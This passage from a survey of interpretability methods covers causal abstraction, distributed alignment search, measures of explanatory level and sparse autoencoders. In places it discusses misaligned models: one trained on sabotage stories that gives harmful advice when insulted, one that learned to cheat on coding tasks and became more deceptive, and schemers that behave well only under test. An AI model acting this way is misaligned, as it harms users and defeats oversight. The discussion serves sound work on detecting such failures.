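This counts at least as much against high-level descriptions, which usually compress more. "A helpful assistant" correctly describes the model trained on 100 sabotage stories in every polite conversation, but is wrong as soon as the user is rude. "Helpful until insulted" would be better, but someone would have to suspect the trigger to write it. Studying a mechanism can sometimes reveal an exception that nobody suspected. For example, Gao and colleagues could work out from their bracket circuit that a very long list would cause the model to make mistakes.

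A defender of high-level explanation can answer that an explanation doesn't have to list the exceptions if it identifies something to measure on every input. Lu and colleagues' limit on drift, for example, applies to any input that moves the activations too far from the assistant, whether or not anyone foresaw that input.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared once bad data made up 25% of the mix for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. Rare failures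 take many samples to find, so this kind of warning would be valuable.

Monitoring works only if the failure affects the quantity being measured. The OpenAI researchers chose their feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and the misbehaviour was common and easy to recognise. When they later ranked features using only the training data, the most important persona features still came in the top 100 of 2.1 million. But to find out which of those features caused harm, they still had to know what harm to test for. They also didn't test a model that misbehaves only after an insult, in which the feature might stay inactive until then. The nonsense strings are a harder case, because a monitor that tracks the Assistant's character may not detect them if Marks and colleagues are right that the strings disrupt the network's portrayal of the Assistant without changing that character.

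## The view that any level will do if it is a causal abstraction

DeepMind's team, Gao, and Hendrycks and Hiscott each recommend a level or a method to start with. Researchers who work on causal abstraction instead accept a description at any level, provided that interventions on it have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out an influential version of the theory for causal models in general in 2019. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and their colleagues have adapted it to neural networks.

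### The consistency condition

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that calculates its value from the values of other variables. The full definition in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) also includes unobserved variables with a probability distribution. A network with fixed weights does not need these because its input determines every activation. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. Its usual causes then no longer affect it, but the variables that depend on it are still calculated from it by the same functions.

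A trained network is a causal model with an enormous number of variables, its activations, and the weights supply the functions. An algorithm for the same task is a causal model with only a few variables. To compare the two, a researcher needs an abstraction map $\tau$, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map $\omega$, which does the same for interventions. Write $L$ for the detailed model, $H$ for the simple one, and $L_i$ for the detailed model after intervention $i$. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if

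$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, where "Run" gives the resulting values of all the variables. On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then makes it in the simple model. Both routes have to end in the same place.

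The most common version of the theory, constructive abstraction, also requires each variable of the simple model to correspond to its own group of variables in the detailed model, with no overlap between groups. The researcher can ignore any variables left over. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, showed that every such simplification combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They illustrate the last with an example from philosophy, a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that a crimson target caused the bird to peck would be misleading, because a scarlet one would have had the same effect. A model that merges all the shades into "red" explains the pecking better.

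### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its test with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose someone claims that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first, as a person might, and that one hidden unit holds $a+b$. Correct answers can't confirm this, because every order of addition gives the same total.

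An interchange intervention can. This is activation patching with an exact prediction attached: the researcher copies the unit's value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. If the base input is $(1,2,3)$ and the source input is $(4,5,7)$, the possible roles of the unit lead to different outputs:

| What the unit holds | Value copied in | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
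| $a+b$ | 9 | $9+3=12$ |
| $b+c$ | 12 | $1+12=13$ |
| $a+b+c$ | 16 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | any | 6 |

The choice of inputs matters because some inputs cannot distinguish the two claims. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used $(4,5,6)$ as their source, for which the claim that the unit holds $b+c$ also predicts 12, since $1+11=12$.

One trial proves little in any case. With numbers from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs of base and source. If the network's output matches the prediction for every pair, and a similar test locates the part that holds $c$, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which is the share of trials in which they do:

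$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N(x;x') = A(x;x')\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs tested, $N(x;x')$ is the network's output on base input $x$ with the value from source input $x'$ swapped in, and $A(x;x')$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

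The copied values always come from real runs so that their meaning is clear. A unit's value on $(4,5,7)$ should represent 9, but an arbitrary value might not represent anything in the algorithm. Unlike a probe, a swap also shows whether the network uses the information, because swapping values it doesn't use has no effect.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways, and a logical procedure can find the answer by comparing matching phrases and working up to the whole sentences. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right about 88% of the time, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, was right 46% of the time. The BERT network's internal states partly followed the causal structure of the logical procedure,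 but the LSTM's showed no sign of it.

### Distributed alignment search

A single unit rarely holds a whole variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small example in which two units hold two input values, but with the axes rotated by 20 degrees. Each unit then contains a mixture of both values, so swapping one unit changes part of each. Rotating the axes back gives each value its own direction.

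Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions $k$, and puts the directions into a matrix $R$ whose $k$ rows are perpendicular and have length one. If $h$ is the layer's activation vector on the base input and $h'$ its vector on the source input, the swap replaces $h$ with

$$h + R^{\top}(Rh' - Rh).$$

This replaces the base run's components along the chosen directions with the source run's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. At first $R$ is arbitrary and the swaps produce the wrong outputs. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swaps are as close as possible to the algorithm's, then measures IIA on new pairs.

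The standard test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One obvious algorithm judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on this task and could not find the two judgements in any groups of neurons, but they found them after rotating the network's activation space.

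DAS finds where a variable might be in the model, but someone has to propose the variable first, so it is more a way to test hypotheses than to generate them.

### Why many levels can pass

The consistency condition allows a network to have more than one abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues demonstrate this with bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their most detailed model has a variable for every comparison. Dropping these variables leaves the list after each pass. Merging the passes gives a model with one variable for each position, which holds that position's whole history. Keeping only the final value of each history gives a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one with no steps in between. All four models describe the same process correctly.

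The simplest description of a network is a model with two variables, the input and the output. It satisfies the condition because it describes nothing inside the network. An exact abstraction of an exact abstraction is also exact, so for GPT-2 small, a record of behaviour, an algorithm and a circuit could in principle all satisfy the condition. Checking the condition can show that one of them is wrong, but if they all satisfy it, the result gives no reason to prefer one.

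According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, a researcher scoring an approximate abstraction also has to decide how to compare the states of the two models, which interventions to include and how often, and how to combine the results. IIA averages the results, while Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's measure takes the worst case, which can be very different from the average, as it was for the name-completion circuit. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful description on some inputs and a looser one elsewhere.

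An algorithm that matches a network more closely isn't always a better explanation of it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a network that follows the hierarchical equality algorithm, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly, but the simpler algorithm lets us say that the network made a mistake and what the mistake was.

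### Using different models for different inputs

If 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation could be mostly right, or right about nothing in particular. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) propose to resolve this ambiguity by letting the explanation vary with the input.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) at each of its 12 layers to look for seven quantities: the three numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, though the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other pairs. They think this is because a transformer can't use the third number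 while processing the second.

The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but they call this the trivial model because it says nothing about how the network reached the answer. It gives a safe fallback. A combined model divides the inputs into groups and applies a different causal model to each. For example, it might add the first two numbers first when the opening number is 3 or less, add the last two first when it is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial model for the rest. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs on which it makes a real claim:

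$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}} .$$

To build one, the researchers test every candidate on swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each candidate, they rank the inputs by how often its predictions are correct and add them in that order, stopping before the IIA falls below a chosen target. They assign the largest of these sets to its candidate. They then repeat the process with the remaining inputs, and assign any that no candidate can cover to the trivial model.

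At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than any of their components when the target was between 90 and 100%, but not when it was 80%. Pîslar and colleagues got clearer results from a second task, in which the network evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". With a target of 100%, single models covered at most half of the 64 possible expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

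This resembles the repair of the oil tank model, but without a Reynolds number to determine which model applies. The procedure produces a list of inputs and must test each one before adding it. Testing 64 or 1,000 inputs is manageable, but a language model can receive far more than anyone could test. Selecting the inputs on which a hypothesis has already succeeded also makes a high score easier to get. To predict anything about a new input, someone would have to find a rule behind the list, such as one based on the size of the first number.

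### Abstraction relative to a set of queries

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, make the purpose of a description part of the definition. They work at Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. In their account, a model comes with a set of queries, and one model is an abstraction of another only with respect to those queries. For a query $Q_H$ about the simple model and the corresponding query $Q_L$ about the detailed one, the condition is

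$$\tau_{\text{out}} \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau_{\text{in}} ,$$

where $\circ$ means "after". One can answer the detailed query and translate the answer, or translate the input and answer the simple query, and the results must be the same.

The ordinary theory is the special case in which each query is for the output given the input and an intervention on some of the variables. A person who only asks about outputs can use the two-variable model, but anyone who also asks about changing an internal variable needs a description that includes it. Falkenhainer and Forbus's program had a similar rule, but Lorenz and Tull's condition does not favour a simple model over a complicated one.

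Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions of translation. In a downward abstraction, every query about the simple model, such as "what happens to the output if I set this variable?" with the value left open, has a counterpart in the detailed model. An upward abstraction starts from particular interventions on the detailed model, many of which may correspond to the same intervention on the simple one. They also define a stricter relation in which every mechanism of the simple model must also match a piece of the detailed model, so a simple model could match on every query and still not meet it.

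Schooltink and Zennaro relax the theory in another way, by allowing several detailed models to fit into different parts of one coarse model. In their example, one study of a forest covers hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, while another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Both can fit into a coarser model of the whole forest. Someone studying a network could similarly combine detailed accounts of the few parts they have examined with a rough account of the whole, although Schooltink and Zennaro don't apply their method to networks.

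### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS uses rotations, so it can only find variables that lie along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates, however contorted. They proved that one can then match any network to any algorithm, under five assumptions:

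- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
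- The network solves the task, so it already gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

None of these is far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The three-number network shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose the network really adds $b$ and $c$ first, but a researcher wants to show that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. As long as the layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can compute $a+b$ from it, put the result in one coordinate, and store everything else in the others. The researcher replaces the 3 in that coordinate with 9, then runs the map in reverse to get ordinary activations. The proof constructs the map so that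 these activations make the network output 12. The swap succeeds only because the map does the calculation. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

The same reasoning applies to Gao's worry about schemers. If the assumptions hold, a researcher using unrestricted maps could perfectly match one network to both an honest algorithm and a scheming one that gives the same answers.

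Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, since a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone can find them. They trained small networks on hierarchical equality and compared three kinds of map: individual neurons, rotations, and flexible maps built from reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the judgements about each pair are easier to find in earlier layers. With the flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location depended on the map. The flexible maps even reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

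For one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their reversible networks, since the information seems to be present.

They also ran the test on name completion, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver in the second half of the sentence is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task. But with flexible maps, models of every size reached 100% IIA before any training, with random weights. The largest model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every stage. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's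 accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they don't solve the task. The experiments therefore suggest that the problem extends beyond the models the theorem covers.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. Small recurrent networks, for example, can store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. But if researchers allow every map, a perfect score is uninformative. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to trade for accuracy, and the same argument about probes, which can also learn a task themselves, was never settled. Even rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own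 accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

### Which maps should count

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that philosophers have faced this problem before. In the late twentieth century, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. The usual answer was to require that the object's causes and effects mirror those of the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is harder to answer because causal abstraction already includes that requirement.

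In reply, they concede that a contorted map is fine if the aim is only to control a network, because a researcher can use it to find exactly what to change in the network to get the effect that the algorithm predicts. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, even when the map is very strange, but they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much.

One small circuit for hierarchical equality calculates whether the first pair matches, then calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of it checks whether the second pair matches. But the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second, so a map exists that translates this circuit into the usual algorithm, which checks each pair separately. Under this map, changing the result for the first pair alone requires fixing the value of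 one part of the circuit and also rewriting how another part calculates the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people won't want to call this the same algorithm, and attribute the reluctance to a sense of what makes a good explanation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child really judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the same method should work with arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. A map unrelated to how the system works gives no reason to expect this. On this view, researchers should prefer maps that still hold on inputs that weren't used to find them, and perhaps after further training. Rotations are a sensible place to start because later layers can easily read information stored along straight directions. Geiger,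 Harding and Icard also say that nobody has yet found a variable in a large pre-trained language model that needs a non-linear map. They expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of system and task.

Some evidence supports this answer. In an additional experiment on name completion, Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the IIA was low. Their main experiments used new sentences with familiar names. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work from 2025 in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. They also suggest that the contorted maps are very hard to learn in practice, but this seems true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, Sutter and colleagues learned the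 maps well enough to get near-perfect scores.

The two groups hold fairly similar views, since Sutter and colleagues also think that generalisation should play a crucial role. But a researcher still has to choose which new inputs to test. New names are easy to supply. To tell whether a model is honest or merely behaves well in tests, however, the researcher needs inputs on which a schemer would stop pretending, and may not have any.

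## The view that a measure can pick the best level

Several descriptions of one network can pass the test for causal abstraction, and in the approaches so far, the choice among them depends largely on what someone wants to know or do. Some philosophers and information theorists have looked for a general standard for how much detail is right, regardless of who is asking. They have proposed that a cause should fit its effect, that causes should determine their effects as reliably as possible, and that an explanation should be short relative to how much it explains.

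### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet patch. "Red" is a proportional cause of the peck, and "scarlet" is too specific.

James Woodward, another philosopher, restated the idea in terms of interventions. A proportional description of a cause accurately describes when each outcome would occur and makes no distinctions that don't affect the outcome. "Scarlet or not scarlet" is inaccurate because it implies that the pigeon would ignore crimson. A variable with a separate value for every shade is accurate but makes needless distinctions. "Red or not red" is accurate and makes no needless distinctions.

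Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the result depends on which variables one considers. Woodward's account allows a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not cyan, so this variable satisfies the definition as well as "red or not red" does. Requiring a variable to cover every way the outcome might come about would exclude this one, but the pigeon might also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The best cause would then be "red, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", which is too general to explain much.

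Many interpretability experiments are like comparing scarlet with cyan. Activation patching, for instance, compares two inputs, and the result for that pair doesn't show how broadly to describe the cause.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that an explanation should identify what someone could have changed to get a different outcome. The long list does this badly because it doesn't reveal which item caused the pecking. "Red" identifies the factor and also covers all the shades that would have had the same effect. But Blanchard thinks the long list may be a good answer to a different question, why pigeons peck in general. The reply deals with Franklin-Hall's example, but it makes the right level depend on the question again. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* explains that Woodward has since revised the definition to compare only the candidate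 variables, which someone still has to supply. According to Blanchard, the revised definition no longer ranks "red" above the variable with a value for every shade.

Proportionality is also limited in scope because, as Franklin-Hall points out, it compares finer and coarser versions of one cause, not an account of a whole system with an account of its parts. One can explain a car's acceleration by the pressure on the pedal or by the workings of the engine. On Woodward's theory, the explanation by the engine is always deeper because it answers more questions about what would have happened under other conditions. By the same reasoning, a complete circuit for name completion would always explain more deeply than the three-step algorithm, even for someone who only wanted to predict the name.

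### Effective information

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues used an existing measure of causal influence to compare descriptions of a system at different levels. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description can contain stronger causal relationships than the most detailed one. He calls this causal emergence.

The measure is effective information, or EI. For a system with $n$ states, a researcher sets the system to each state equally often and records the probabilities of the next state. EI is the average number of bits that the chosen state gives about the next one:

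$$\mathrm{EI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(P_i \,\|\, \bar P), \qquad D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

Here $P_i$ gives the probabilities of the next state after setting state $i$, $\bar P$ is the average of all the $P_i$, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ.

Take a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to any of those three, while state 4 always stays put. Averaged over all the interventions, each next state has a probability of 1/4. After state 1, 2 or 3, the three possible next states have a probability of 1/3 each, which gives $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits. After state 4 the next state is certain, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. So

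$$\mathrm{EI} = \frac{3(0.415) + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Merging the first three states into one gives a description with two states, A for the merged state and B for the fourth. Each state always leads to itself. Each has an average probability of 1/2, so each gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and EI is 1 bit. The coarse description has fewer states, but its transitions are certain. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), which includes this example, proposes a rival score that is 2 at both levels before any adjustment for the number of states.

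A trained network's input fully determines its activations, so a coarse description of them can't raise effective information (EI) by removing noise. It can still raise EI by merging states that have the same effect. In Hoel's example of six logic gates with no randomness, the best coarse description raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

Critics object to the assumption that the interventions are uniform. In the four-state system, the coarse description's whole gain comes from changing how often each state is set. The fine description sets states 1 to 3 three quarters of the time, while the coarse description sets A, which merges them, only half the time. If a researcher uses the coarse weights for both, setting states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time, the fine description also carries 1 bit. When the interventions match, a coarse description can never carry more information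 than the fine one, because merging states can't add information.

*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's account, adds that the coarse interventions in that account are ambiguous. "Put the system in A" could mean setting state 1, 2 or 3. That is harmless here because all three have the same effects, but Hoel also allows merging states that behave differently, and defines the coarse intervention as the average of the fine ones. The result of a real experiment would then depend on which fine state the experimenter set. An exact causal abstraction wouldn't allow such a merger. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions of Hoel's theory add a different safeguard, which requires the coarse states to also predict the fine ones to a set accuracy.

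*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) responded to the suspicion that the effect was a quirk of one measure. It examined more than a dozen others and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) then revised the theory. Hoel argues that the revised theory doesn't depend on uniform interventions, but he still recommends them at each level, because otherwise one would have to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved.

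The revised score is in effect EI divided by its largest possible value, $\log_2 n$. For the four-state system, this is 0.41 in the fine description and 1 in the coarse one. Hoel now scores each level by what it adds to the finer ones, instead of looking for a single best level. The four separate states contribute 0.41 and the coarser levels the remaining 0.59.

Dividing by $\log_2 n$ makes the gain less dependent on the interventions, but it also gives higher scores to descriptions with fewer states. With the matched interventions above, both descriptions carry 1 bit, yet the fine one scores 1/2 and the coarse one scores 1. Preferring fewer states for simplicity may be sensible, but the higher score doesn't show that the coarse states have extra causal power.

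*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the calculation to every way of merging a system's states. In a five-state example, only five of the 52 possible groupings contributed anything, and the one that contributed most was also the most intuitive. But an eight-state system has 4,140 groupings, and the method requires the probability of every transition. Nobody could run the full calculation on a language model's activations, though Jansma and Hoel offer a shortcut for larger systems.

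Researchers have started to measure emergence in trained networks, though not with EI. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, studied a network in which 500 units with fixed random connections feed a trained layer of 10 units. It learned to predict the next step of simulated systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. They summarised the trained layer by its three main directions, $V$, and compared how well $V$ predicts its own future with how well the individual units $X^i$ predict it:

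$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{i=1}^{500} I(X^i_t;V_{t+1}) .$$

$I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another. The calculation also corrects for information that pairs of units share. $\Psi$ fell for roughly the first 10 passes through the training data and then rose for the rest of training. When the targets were scrambled in order, which left no pattern over time to learn, $\Psi$ never recovered.

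The coarse description therefore became more self-contained as the network learned its task. But $\Psi$ stayed negative throughout, and only a positive value establishes emergence. Rajpal and Goodman attribute this to the number of units, because the sum counts information again for every unit that shares it. They also chose the three directions beforehand, so they tracked one coarse description through training and did not select the best one.

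### Description length

Imagine sending someone a set of data by sending an explanation of it, followed by corrections wherever the explanation is wrong. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while a very detailed one takes a long time to state. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the explanation $E$ with the smallest total:

$$\text{bits to state } E \;+\; \text{bits to correct its errors}.$$

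Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a variant of this to choose the size of an SAE. They fix the amount of error they will tolerate and look for the shortest description within that limit. Suppose the SAE has a list of $D$ features, of which $L_0$ are active on a typical token. Each active feature takes $\log_2 D$ bits to identify and $B$ bits to give its strength, so the cost per token is at most about

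$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A longer list usually means that fewer features are active at once, but each one takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared a published SAE for GPT-2 with the two extremes, allowing 7 bits for each number:

| Description of the activations | Numbers sent | Length of list | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
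| Published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | about 2,006 |

The paper prints 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies two terms that its own formula adds. With the terms added, the SAE's description is still the shortest, but by much less. The comparison also favors the SAE unfairly, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact. But the figures leave out the bits needed to send the list itself, and in the last row that number would be very large.

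They then used the method to choose among SAEs of different sizes, trained on images of handwritten digits and matched for reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs used many features per image, each a small fragment of a digit. The widest SAE used only a few, which looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate size, whose features were pen strokes that appear in several digits. SAE researchers often aim for as few active features as possible, which would have favoured the widest SAE.

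Counting bits can also penalize unnecessary feature splitting in an SAE. Suppose two properties are each present half the time, independently. An SAE with one feature for each needs 1 bit per feature, or 2 bits. It could instead have three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", each active a quarter of the time. The average number of active features falls from 1 to 0.75, but the description grows to 2.43 bits. If the two properties always occurred together, the feature for "both" would need 1 bit and the other two none, so the split would shorten the description from 2 bits to 1.

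A short description isn't necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately. Even then, the method measures how well the features describe the activations, and some features that help describe them have little effect on what the network does next. The selected features may not be basic units either.

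### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* treats brevity as one of many explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation of a network's mechanism must at least make testable predictions and trace a chain of causes. Beyond that, the main virtues are:

- **Accuracy:** it makes the data used to find it probable.
- **Precision:** it rules out much of what might have happened.
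- **Unification:** it connects separate observations.
- **Consistency:** it doesn't contradict itself.
- **Simplicity:** it involves few entities, takes few bits to state, or is the output of a short program.
- **Fruitfulness:** it predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary:** no small change would improve it.
- **Lawfulness:** it appeals to general principles about networks.

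Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. They define an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity},$$

which means that no small edit raises this value. With both terms in bits, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. But minimum description length requires the best explanation overall, whereas several quite different explanations could each be hard to vary. A network's circuit and its algorithm might both qualify.

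They rate circuits highly for accuracy and testability but poorly for unification, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time without asking how it relates to others. They give the virtues no numerical weights and say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. Their list can show that one explanation is worse than another in every respect, but not whether a short, rough explanation is better than a long, accurate one.

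### Where the measures disagree

The measures all give better scores to explanations that ignore differences with no effect. For name completion in ordinary sentences, they could all support an account close to the three-step algorithm, since the store and the drink don't change which name the model predicts. But someone has to decide what the explanation is about before applying any of the measures, and the level it picks depends on that decision.

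Proportionality requires choosing which effect to explain. If the effect is which name gets the higher probability, the cause is which name occurs only once. If the effect is the exact probability, the wording of the sentence may matter too. Description length requires choosing which data to encode. The three steps encode the model's choices of name efficiently, because correcting for its 0.7% error rate takes only about 0.06 bits per sentence. They are almost useless for encoding its activations, which would require something like an SAE.

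Effective information depends on the states and the interventions. A model with two states can't score more than 1 bit, so a finer account that reliably distinguished many probabilities would score higher than the two-state account, "Mary or John". Hoel's revised score removes this advantage, and the two-state account could rank just as high under it.

The measures can also conflict on a dangerous exception. The model trained on stories of sabotage gave harmful advice only to users who insulted it, and then only 16% of the time. If the effect being explained is harmful advice, a proportional explanation has to include the insult. But if half the interventions are insults and half are polite, EI is only about 0.09 bits out of a possible 1, because even insulted users usually get harmless advice.

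The shortest description depends on how often people insult the model. If only one conversation in a million goes wrong, identifying it takes about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of text take up. "A helpful assistant" plus that correction would then be shorter than "a helpful assistant unless insulted". A safety researcher would want the longer description because the exception could cause harm, which none of these measures accounts for.

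## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Researchers can use the measures in the previous section to pick a level only after they decide what to explain. That decision would matter less if a network had natural parts, because researchers could then find the right level instead of choosing it. Falkenhainer and Forbus could take boilers and pumps for granted because engineers had built the plant out of them. Nobody assigns functions to the parts of a network before training, so researchers have to look for the parts afterwards. If natural parts exist, researchers using different methods should find the same ones.

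### Features in SAEs of different sizes

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features it can learn. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would learn the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains no feature that splits into smaller ones.

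"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. Its method, SAE stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. This is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of features. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the added feature duplicates it.

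Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. Adding such features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that feature was active. So the smaller SAE was missing information, and wasn't just a coarser version of the larger one. Leask and colleagues found new features at each further doubling in size they plotted, up to 12,288 features.

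Some of the larger SAE's other features were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller SAE, but others resembled several of its features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so it favours a single "blue square" feature even if the network represents the colour and the shape separately.

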